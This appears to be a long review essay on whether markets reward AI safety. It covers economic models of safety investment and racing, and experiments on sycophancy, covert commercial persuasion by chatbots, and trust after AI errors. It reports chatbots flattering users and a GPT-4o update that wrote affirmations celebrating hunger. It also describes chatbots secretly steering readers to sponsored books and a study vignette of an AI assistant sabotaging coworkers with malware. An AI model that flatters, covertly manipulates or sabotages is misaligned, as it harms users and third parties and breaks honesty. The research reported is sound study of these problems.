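In the simplest example, a provider raises the safety of a product from zero to x at a cost of x². A deployer then raises it from x to y at a cost of (y − x)². The product earns revenue of y, which the two have agreed to share equally. Without regulation, the provider stops at 0.25 and the deployer adds another 0.25, for a final safety level of 0.5. Each makes a profit of 0.1875.

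Now a regulator requires the deployer's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below its current level. The provider can then do no safety work, because the law will make the deployer do it. The deployer raises safety from zero to 0.49, which leaves the product slightly less safe than it was before the rule. The provider's profit rises to 0.245, while the deployer's falls to just 0.0049, which is still better than leaving the market.

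The drop in safety is tiny here, but Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard reduces safety however the two companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. The drop is larger when the provider gets more of the revenue. A standard at or above the unregulated level cannot reduce safety.

The disagreement with Tsoy comes partly from when the companies negotiate. Laufer and colleagues assume that they divide the revenue before the provider invests, so a provider that does nothing still receives its share. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate after the provider has invested, and a less safe model brings a lower fee. A long contract signed before the provider trains its next model is closer to Laufer and colleagues' assumption, while fees renegotiated with every release are closer to Tsoy's. The two models also assume different costs. Tsoy's deployers can always buy more data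 at the same price, so they replace whatever the provider omits. In Laufer and colleagues' model, each further improvement costs the deployer more than the last.

Regulating both companies can raise both companies' profits. If the provider must reach 0.5 and the deployer must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. A voluntary agreement would not hold, because once the provider had reached 0.5, the deployer would prefer to add only 0.25, earning 0.3125 and leaving the provider with 0.125. A legal standard lets each company rely on the other, and Laufer and colleagues suggest this as one reason why AI companies sometimes ask for regulation. But in their model, companies earn more revenue for every unit of safety they add, which is true only if buyers can recognise safety.

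### Is alignment a tax or a windfall?

Tsoy assumes that additional safety data never makes a model less useful. He puts any conflict between safety and usefulness into the term *a*, the penalty that no amount of data removes. Many AI researchers expect this conflict to be important. They use "alignment tax" to mean the extra cost, delay or lost usefulness that comes from aligning a system. For example, training an image classifier to resist deliberately misleading pictures can make it worse at recognising ordinary ones. An AI agent that asks permission before every purchase is slower than one that buys without asking.

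Other people in the industry reply that alignment is often profitable. Companies train chatbots partly by asking people to rate answers and adjusting the model towards the ones they prefer. This costs money, but few businesses would pay for a chatbot that insulted their customers or helped them plan crimes. A company that sells a research assistant to scientists has an even stronger reason to make it truthful, because its customers' reputations depend on the answers. If many safety measures are profitable in this way, researchers can reduce risk by finding more of them, and companies will adopt them in their own interest.

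Both sides can be right about the same measure, because the first dollar spent on safety usually earns more than the last. Suppose that safety data costs one of the two travel agencies 0.002 per unit and its rival's cost stays at 0.4. Going from one unit to four costs the firm 0.006 and raises its profit, before that expense, by 0.0284. Going from four to sixteen costs 0.024 and adds only 0.0164. The firm would stop at a little over six units, because any more safety data would cost more than it earned and so act as a tax.

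The safety measures that customers value are not necessarily the ones that prevent the worst outcomes. Customers can tell within minutes whether a chatbot is polite, but they cannot tell whether months of testing have made it less likely to deceive its developers. That testing also delays the company's release by months.

### When safety slows a company down

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that safety attracts no customers and only makes it harder to finish first. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. When μ is high, winning depends much more on capability than on skimping on safety.

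The winner's AI works with probability s. If it works, the winner receives 1 and each losing team receives 1 − e, where e measures enmity. Otherwise there is a disaster and every team receives 0. At e = 0 a team does not care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The equilibrium is easiest to find when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If they all choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s on average, while losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so the advantage of winning is se. The higher chance of winning adds εse/μ to the team's expected payoff, but its AI is also more dangerous if it wins, which subtracts ε/n. These amounts are equal at the equilibrium, s = μ/(en).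 If μ/(en) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

When μ is 2 and e is 1, teams in a two-team race choose complete safety. In a five-team race, they choose a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The formulas for the other cases give the following risks with the same μ and e.

| What the teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
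| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, more information generally makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to catch up. If all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level depends on how far ahead it is. With enmity (e) at 1, a team with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster, while a team with a lead of 1 or more takes no risk. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, publishing every team's capability can be less dangerous than letting each team know only its own.

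When skill is important enough and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams reduces the risk. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five. In the other two cases in the table, adding teams never makes the race safer.

Reducing enmity always lowers the risk if there is any. For five teams that know nothing about capabilities, with μ at 2, reducing enmity, e, from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through shared technology, joint projects and mergers.

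Nobody knows the right values of μ and e for real AI companies, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes a single race, with no customers who might leave after a smaller failure. But it shows how competition can discourage caution even when a disaster would be as bad for the company that causes it as for everyone else. Being safer increases a firm's sales in Tsoy's market but reduces a team's chance of winning the race. An AI company can face both situations at once if it sells chatbots to businesses while trying to develop superintelligence before its rivals.

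### Agreements to be careful

Teams in a race might all prefer to slow down together. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes this as a collective action problem. Competition gives each company a reason to develop AI faster and invest less in making it safe, secure and socially beneficial. But the paper suggests that many companies would prefer levels of risk closer to what is best for society. These companies could cooperate if each expected the others to.

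Suppose two companies can either release carefully or rush. If both are careful, each gets 10, and if both rush, each gets 4. If only one rushes, it gets 12 and the careful one gets 0. Each company does better by rushing, whatever the other does, although both would get more if both were careful than if both rushed.

A fine or a loss of customers might reduce the reward for rushing alone from 12 to 8. A company that expects the other to be careful with probability p now gets 10p on average from being careful and 8p + 4(1 − p) from rushing, so it will be careful if p is above two-thirds. If the careful company also gets, say, 2 instead of 0 when its rival rushes, p only has to be above one-half. Companies may therefore not need to trust each other completely to cooperate, if outsiders can make rushing less profitable or reduce what a careful company loses when its rival rushes.

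When safety attracts customers, an agreement between competitors can instead reduce it. The two travel agencies each lost 0.0042 because both bought safety measures, and they would have been willing to agree not to. Customers would then have paid higher prices for a product with more accidents. A competition authority would therefore need to know whether companies want to agree on safety because safety measures slow them down or because competing on safety is expensive.

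### Can several misaligned providers serve a user well?

The models so far treat safety as something a company can buy more or less of. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether competition between AI providers can protect a user even when the providers' systems have different objectives from hers.

The main example is a doctor who consults medical AI models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are three such models, each from a different company. Each scores drugs by their benefit to the patient's health, but adds a bonus of 0.3 for its own company's drug. No single model matches the doctor's preferences. But when the three scores are averaged, every drug gets the same bonus of 0.1, so the average ranks the drugs as the doctor would.

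The formal condition is that some weighted average of the providers' utilities, plus a constant, is within ε of the user's utility in every situation. The weights cannot be negative, and nobody has to know them. In one version of the game, the providers fix how their models will behave, and the user then chooses the model that serves her best. Collina and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium she does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned model. Utilities run from 0 to 1, so if ε is 0.05, she loses at most 0.1 on that scale.

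In the proof, any provider could offer a perfectly honest model, and the user would choose it. In equilibrium no provider wants to do this, so each must like the current outcome at least as much as the honest one. The same must hold for the weighted average of their preferences. That average is almost the same as the user's own preferences, so the current outcome cannot be much worse for her than honest advice. In the drug example, if one company's model steers the doctor towards an inferior drug, the other two companies would rather she had honest advice, and either can provide it.

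Collina and colleagues also study users who consult all the models before each decision. Such a user does about equally well if an aligned model could have taught her the best action. With some further assumptions about what she and the models know, a similar guarantee covers users who sometimes choose wrongly.

Biases cancel out only if they differ. Suppose the patient could also have physiotherapy, which none of the companies sells. The average of the three models still gives every drug a bonus of 0.1 and physiotherapy none, and adding a fourth drug company would not remove this bias. Similarly, if every chatbot company profits from flattering users or keeping them talking, competition between the companies does not protect users from that shared motive.

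The providers in this model also care only about what the user does, and gain nothing from being chosen. Real AI companies want subscriptions, which may lead them to offer whatever the user finds most appealing. The user also has to judge correctly which AI model serves her best, which is hardest with credence goods, where she most needs the protection.

Collina and colleagues tested whether mixtures of models come closer to a user's preferences than single models. In one test, a language model scored 1,000 ethical scenarios, and the researchers treated its scores as the user's values. They then produced 100 imperfect copies of the model by rewording its instructions 100 ways. The best weighted average had about 52% less squared error than the best single copy. In a similar test on films, where the target was real viewers' average rating, the reduction was about 71%. A simple average did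 poorly in both tests, and for films it was worse than the best single copy.

The results were similar when the instructions described people with distinct outlooks, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst or a fan of action films. In a third test, the researchers compared real people's answers to American opinion surveys with those of nine language models. Weighted combinations of the models' answers again came closer to individual people than the best single model did.

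These tests make the condition more plausible without establishing it. The theorem requires a mixture close to the user's preferences in every situation, while the tests measured average error. Errors from rewording one model's instructions are also likely to cancel out, while those from commercial motives may not. The researchers then computed equilibria for small artificial markets with up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theory guarantees, and in most cases adding a second provider helped her considerably. The researchers acknowledge that real companies may not reach such an equilibrium, real users may not make the best use of what they learn, and different users want different things.

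The table sets out the assumptions behind each prediction.

| Model | What safety or honesty does for a company | Who loses from a failure | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoy | Reduces accident costs and wins sales from rivals | The deployer at fault, and the provider through lower fees | Deployers invest more than is best for industry profit, while the provider may invest too little |
| Laufer and colleagues | Raises revenue that provider and deployer share | Both companies, through lower revenue | A weak rule for the deployer alone can reduce safety, while well-chosen rules for both can raise safety and profits |
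| Armstrong and colleagues | Makes success safer but winning less likely | Every team equally | Enmity, information and additional teams usually increase the risk |
| Askell, Brundage and Hadfield | Lowers a risk that many companies dislike, but slows them down | Companies and society | Competition reduces investment in responsible development unless companies can cooperate |
| Collina and colleagues | Stops a rival from steering the user's decisions | The user, and providers with different biases | The user does nearly as well as with an aligned model if the providers' biases cancel out |

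## Experiments on which assistants users prefer

Several of these models rest on the assumption that people choose the assistant that serves them best. Researchers have tested this mainly by studying sycophancy, because they can change a chatbot's instructions to make it more or less flattering and see which version people like. But a user may enjoy an answer at first and think worse of it after learning how the chatbot arrived at it. The answer may also harm someone outside the conversation.

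### Advice about a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often chatbots approve of what their users have done. They gave 11 language models 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 Reddit posts in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions such as lying or forging a signature. Human advisers endorsed the user's conduct in 39% of the advice requests, and the models endorsed it much more often. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit posts and endorsed the action in 47% of the statements.

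Overall, the paper reports that AI affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This seems to mean percentage points, since the Reddit posts were selected so that the human rate was zero. The rates also leave out answers that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved, which were most of the answers to the advice requests.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), covers only two of the experiments but gives the chatbots' instructions. The researchers told one version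 of OpenAI's GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

After the live chats, the flattered participants were about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been in the right, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated the answers 0.46 points higher for quality (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.66) and rated themselves 0.61 points more likely to use the chatbot again (0.33 to 0.88). They also had more trust in its competence and morality.

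Some of the harm fell on the other person in the dispute. In messages to that person, 75% of participants who had met with disapproval from the chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had met with approval. A person who never gets an apology isn't the chatbot's customer and may not know that a chatbot was involved.

The flattered users did not seem to recognise the flattery either. According to the preprint, they described their chatbot as objective or fair about as often as users of the disapproving one did. People can, however, recognise heavy flattery when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as more sycophantic than restrained ones by 2.3 standard deviations, a very large difference.

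Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of their participants may simply have disliked being scolded. Participants could also say they intended to return without having to do so. The paper concludes that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, but ratings given after a single conversation are fairly weak evidence about a market.

### A neutral alternative

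In one of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged their views. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the one that agreed with them (margin of error about four points). If all three had been equally popular, each would have been chosen by a third of participants.

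People who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Most users preferred the sycophantic chatbot, but 45% did not choose it after trying it, which leaves many potential customers for a company that wants to sell a more candid one.

The appeal of flattery also lasted. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, those who talked regularly with the sycophantic chatbot kept finding it more helpful than users of a neutral chatbot found theirs. They were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory. Even so, users who become less satisfied with other people have no obvious reason to blame the chatbot or cancel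 their subscription.

The same researchers asked 228 people what kinds of support they wanted and from whom. They wanted emotional support and reassurance much more from friends and family than from AI. The sycophantic chatbot provided both, and users liked it for making them feel understood.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found a similar difference between what people ask for and what they like. They cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. They then prepared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, one told to flatter mildly, one told to flatter heavily, and one given no special instructions. When a questioner kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to prioritize accuracy was right 81.9% of the time,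 the version without special instructions 59.6%, and the heavily flattering version 8.7%.

Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of the four versions. Another 198 used one of the versions to get feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. The finished emails were about equally good whichever version people had used.

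Users in this experiment felt the discomfort of disagreement but saw no benefit from it, because the tasks gave them little chance to find out whether the assistant was right. Someone who follows bad advice about a tax return might discover the mistake an hour later, but nobody learns that quickly that their opinion on the four-day week was wrong. Extra flattery didn't improve ratings over the ordinary version either, although each study had only about fifty people per version, so a small difference could easily have gone undetected.

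### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already experienced something similar with real customers. In late April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision in unusual detail.

OpenAI trains the model to give responses that score well on several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

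The update did well in most of OpenAI's tests before release. The company gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, to compare it with the old one, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were mostly worried about its tone, and OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company had to decide whether a few testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back a model that users seemed to like. It released the model, and later described this as "the wrong call".

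OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version. Besides complimenting users excessively, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT wrote some, including one that celebrated hunger.

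This is fairly good evidence for the market argument. Users complained, and OpenAI, which had 500 million weekly users, withdrew the update in less than a week without waiting for a regulator. But customer approval had also persuaded OpenAI to release the update. Users in the test had judged it by whether they liked it, and the problem became clear only when a much larger audience used it, including people deliberately looking for bad answers.

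The reversal also removed only the extra flattery that the update had added. The flattering replies in Cheng and colleagues' imagined disputes came from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, released long before the update. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what users wrote online about sycophancy. In about 1.3% of the discussions, users complained that it had damaged trust, and some users welcomed it, including one who claimed to be a mental health professional.

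OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. It also promised to let users choose between several default personalities. Giving long-term satisfaction more weight addresses the problem directly, but offering a choice of personalities may not, because about half of users will choose a sycophantic one if Ibrahim and colleagues' participants are typical.

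### Flattery beyond the usual level

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found no demand for more flattery from chatbots. Such demand would give companies a reason to keep adding it. The study's 1,510 participants faced tasks such as investing money, estimating a tax bill and deciding how much to give a stranger, and most tasks involved real payments. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked it over with a chatbot first. Some chatbots behaved like ordinary commercial products, and others were instructed to be more sycophantic.

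Even the ordinary chatbot tended to take the user's side, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, a choice the researchers carried out for a random 1% of participants. These differences are tiny, and the last is only weakly significant, but all three are the opposite of what a demand for more flattery would produce.

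The ordinary chatbot also did less harm than most experts expected. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further in the direction they were already leaning. Instead, the chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations on average. In tasks with a correct answer, it reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. It flattered its users but also mentioned things they hadn't thought of.

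Conlon and Schwardmann's results probably differ from Cheng and colleagues' largely because of the subject. A person choosing between a savings account and an investment fund has less pride at stake than someone who has just fallen out with her sister. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared the chatbot with no advice, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one.

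Naveed and Fain, unlike Conlon and Schwardmann, tested a chatbot less flattering than the ordinary one, and its users rated it worse. Together, the two experiments suggest that customers punish a company for flattering them either much more or much less than its rivals do. Conlon and Schwardmann say that companies may already have matched the level users like best. They tested 54 other models from eight companies, and every one gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, with no significant increase in this imbalance since 2024. Competition may therefore keep sycophancy from getting worse without giving any company a reason to reduce it.

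### Sponsored books

A chatbot can also serve a third party while appearing to serve its user. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book from a large catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. On the search page, they moved these books towards the top of the results. One chatbot showed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, while others had instructions to persuade people to choose them.

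| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, placed near the top | 22.4% (18.3 to 26.5) | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, shown first | 26.8% (22.5 to 31.2) | 3.6% |
| Chatbot, persuading | 61.2% (56.4 to 65.9) | 17.9% |
| Chatbot, persuading, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% (50.6 to 60.4) | 35.1% |
| Chatbot, persuading while hiding its purpose | 40.7% (35.9 to 45.5) | 9.5% |

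The brackets show 95% confidence intervals. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact sponsored, and it is zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Only 22% of participants who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, compared with 15% of those who used the one that hid its purpose. Labels made detection more common but did not significantly reduce the number of people who took a sponsored book.

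Participants who used a chatbot were also more satisfied than those who used the search page. When the researchers offered each participant a dollar in place of the book they had chosen, those the chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as the others.

Salvi and colleagues then explained the experiment, told participants which books were sponsored, and repeated the offer. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups, compared with an insignificant 1.2 points among people who had used the search page. About a third of the persuasion groups had kept their book at first, so roughly one in seven of those people changed their minds. Some people therefore objected to the steering once they knew about it, but most who had wanted the book still wanted it.

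That is less surprising than it sounds, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and were no worse than the others. A real sponsor might pay to promote something overpriced. Participants were also choosing a free book, and people might be much angrier to learn that a chatbot had steered them towards an expensive loan. On the other hand, the researchers told every participant what had happened. Real customers would usually have to wait for a journalist or an employee to find out, and until then the company's chance of being caught could stay too low to make honesty more profitable.

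### What people say they would pay

People say they would pay to avoid advertising. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each respondent chose six times between two hypothetical subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in price, whether people at the company read users' conversations, whether the company trained its models on those conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

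Because the features and prices varied independently, Zou, who works at the company Profound, could estimate how much each one affected users' choices. Removing human review of conversations raised the chance that a user would choose a plan by 11.6 percentage points, while each extra dollar a month lowered it by about one point, so avoiding human review was worth an estimated $11.20 a month. Avoiding sponsored answers was worth $6.46 a month, and avoiding use in training was worth $2.97. Zou gives no confidence intervals for these prices. For highly sensitive tasks, the value of avoiding human review rose to $15.24.

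These are large sums for products that many people use for free, and companies may not be able to collect them. More than 80% of Zou's respondents were concerned about how companies use their data, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Some of them might well pay for privacy if they knew how much they currently had, so the 18% figure isn't proof of indifference.

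Answers about hypothetical purchases also depend heavily on the question. Respondents in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) were unwilling to hand over personal data, including their chatbot history, even for a $200-a-month premium subscription. This is hard to reconcile with Zou's figure of $2.97 for keeping conversations out of training. The questions differ, and people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, but neither survey required anyone to hand over money or data.

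In some experiments, participants' choices have real financial consequences. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants talk to four AI models and bid for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers pick one model at random. If the bid is at least as high as the cost of providing the service, the participant gets the subscription at that cost, and otherwise there is no sale. Someone who values the service at £5 has no reason to bid £3, since she could miss the chance to buy it for £4, or £8, since she might have to pay £7. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) uses real payments to measure what participants would give up for a label that guarantees against a data leak.

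Even a well-designed bid does not capture how hard it is for real customers to verify a company's promises. When a survey says that nobody will read the user's conversations, participants treat this as true. A real subscriber has to take the company's word for it, and she may never find out if the company breaks its promise. Privacy and freedom from advertising also benefit the person who pays, so a company cannot infer from any of these prices what it could charge for an assistant that urges its user to apologise to her sister, or that refuses to help her deceive an employer.

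### Where users reward reliability

There is better evidence that people pay attention to quality they can check. Conlon and Schwardmann randomly varied the model behind their chatbots. Participants, who didn't know which model was which, rated GPT-5.2 as 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o and were 5.6 percentage points more likely to ask for it again, almost four times the effect of extra sycophancy. The experiment doesn't separate honesty from general ability, but it shows that a company can win users by making a better model without making it more flattering.

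In Zou's survey, 76% of people who used Anthropic's assistant Claude ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of those who knew of it but did not use it. This gives some support to the idea that experience builds trust, but Zou points out that the survey cannot show whether using an assistant makes people trust it or trusting it makes them more likely to use it. Among the 592 people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% put Claude higher.

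Despite users' trust in it, Claude was the main assistant of 7.0% of users (plus or minus 1.2 points), compared with 58.2% (plus or minus 2.3) for ChatGPT. But Claude's share of coding tasks was 33%, close to ChatGPT's 39%. Zou did not test why Claude did better in coding, and general coding ability may explain most of it. Coding is also an unusual use of chatbots because a program that doesn't work often fails as soon as the user runs it, even if the assistant was pleasant.

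## Experiments on trust after a machine's error

Most of the experiments on sycophancy measured what people thought of an assistant that had not visibly failed, but the cat argument depends on what people do after a visible failure. Psychologists were studying this well before chatbots became popular. Their best-known finding is that people give up on a machine after seeing it make mistakes, even if they make more mistakes themselves.

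### Algorithm aversion

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) described five studies in which participants could earn a bonus for accurate forecasts. In three studies, participants estimated how well business students had done, using details from the students' applications. In the other two, they estimated how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. Some participants first saw a statistical model make forecasts and learned how far off each one was. Others saw a human's forecasts (often their own), both sets, or neither. All participants then chose whether to tie their bonus to the model's next forecasts or the human's.

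The model was more accurate than the human forecasters, whose forecasts contained 15% to 29% more error in the student task and 90% to 97% more in the airline task. In the first study, most participants who had not seen the model's forecasts chose it, but most of those who had seen them did not. Even people who had watched the model outperform a human were less likely to choose it. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a human who made the same mistakes.

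People often favour an algorithm when they have not just watched it fail. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, ran six experiments. In most of them, people made an estimate, read some advice and then revised the estimate. They moved further towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

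These results fit the wider literature fairly well. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, cite meta-analyses and reviews that consistently identify perceived accuracy as a main source of trust in automated systems. If so, people start out willing to trust a machine and become less willing when they see it make errors.

In the 2015 studies, people could always turn to a human instead. This matters for Russell's argument because someone annoyed with a chatbot may find another chatbot the most convenient alternative. Algorithm aversion would then hurt the first chatbot's company without reducing the use of AI, unless the error also damaged trust in the second chatbot.

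### How far one error should move a belief

Losing trust after a failure is often reasonable, because the failure is evidence about the system. It is hard to say how much trust a person should lose.

Suppose a user believes her assistant answers 80% of questions correctly, and holds this belief as firmly as if it rested on four earlier answers. Under a standard application of Bayes' rule, the next answer should change her belief by (f − m)/(n + 1), where m is her current belief, n is the number of earlier answers it is worth, and f is 1 if the next answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer lowers her belief from 80% to 64%, while a right one raises it only to 84%. If her belief were worth 99 earlier answers, a wrong answer would lower it only to 79.2%.

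So a sharp fall in trust after one failure can be rational if the user has little experience of the system. Most people have never owned a household robot, so one bad week with one could reasonably change their minds. The example also explains why failures seem to count for more than successes, since someone who expects a system to work learns little when it does.

Biswas and colleagues tested whether people follow this rule. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated AI on three tasks of ten questions each, answering each question themselves or letting the AI answer it. The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 30% for finding grammatical errors, 60% for planning a trip and 90% for answering questions about pictures. After each question, participants saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to get the next one right. To measure how firmly participants held their beliefs,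 the researchers asked them at the start of each task what their estimate would be after one right answer from the AI, and what it would be after one wrong answer.

Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required (0.52 of the full step, standard error 0.06). In the example, the user's belief would fall from 80% to about 72% instead of 64%.

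This may be consistent with the research on algorithm aversion, where people reacted too strongly to errors, because a small change in belief can change a decision. A user who thinks she would answer 75% of the questions correctly herself will let the assistant answer when she rates its accuracy at 80%, but not when she rates it at 72%. In the experiment, rating the AI's accuracy ten points higher raised the odds that a participant let it answer by nearly a fifth, and participants who were more confident in themselves were less likely to let it answer. After a modest loss of trust, a company may therefore lose many customers if they have a good alternative, but very few if they don't.

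Participants also carried their impressions from one task to the next. Those who rated the AI ten points higher at the end of one task rated it about three points higher at the start of another. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational, because in their design accuracy at grammar did not predict accuracy at planning trips. That standard seems too strict. Participants didn't know how the researchers had set the AI's accuracy, and a real system that fails at one task may well have been built carelessly in general.

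### From one system to all of them

When people's impression of an AI carries over from grammar to travel, it is still an impression of a single AI. A scandal can ruin an industry only if people also think worse of other companies' products.

There is some evidence that people who see one algorithm fail trust other algorithms less. Biswas and colleagues describe a "one bad apple" effect found by Richardson and colleagues, whose participants made forecasts and sorted items into categories with the help of several algorithms. If one algorithm performed poorly, people became less willing to use other, unrelated ones. Longoni, Cian and Kyung found something similar in 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, who read about mistakes in government welfare programmes. Reading about an AI's mistake made participants think worse of other AI systems with similar responsibilities, while a human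 official's mistake had less effect on their view of other officials. The researchers call this "algorithmic transference" and explain it by people's belief that algorithms resemble one another more than people do.

Those studies concern poor performance, but Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested the spread of moral judgements. In their first study, 720 Americans read about an assistant in an office with an important deadline. Half read that the assistant was a chatbot, and half that it was human. In one version of the story, the assistant downloaded malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind, and many of its colleagues got into trouble for poor work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and did its job.

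Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to do bad and good things, such as breaking the law or saving someone at risk to itself. They also rated how much moral concern it deserved. Finally, they answered the same questions about either chatbot assistants or human assistants in general.

The second study, with 684 participants, differed from the first in three ways. The assistant had a name, Ezal, which earlier testing had shown to sound neither especially human nor especially artificial. Participants judged all AIs and all humans instead of only assistants, and everyone rated both groups. The table gives the average ratings for bad behaviour, from 1 to 7, for the assistant's own group.

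| Group | After the harmless story | After the sabotage story | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first study) | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human assistants (first study) | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| AIs in general (second study) | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Humans in general (second study) | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

In the first study, one assistant's sabotage damaged the reputation of its whole group, whether it was a chatbot or a human, with no statistically significant difference between the two. In the second study, sabotage by an AI named Ezal still damaged the reputation of all AIs, but sabotage by a human assistant had no detectable effect on the reputation of all humans.

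Some of these effects are large. Judging by the spread of the ratings, the increase is almost 0.9 standard deviations for chatbot assistants and about 0.8 for AIs in general. Partial eta squared measures how much of the variation in ratings a factor explains, after setting aside the variation explained by other factors. In the first study, the assistant's behaviour explained 13% of this variation in ratings of the group's bad behaviour, 6% in ratings of its good behaviour and 2% in ratings of the moral concern it deserved. People therefore expected much more harm from other chatbots, but were only slightly less willing to treat them with respect.

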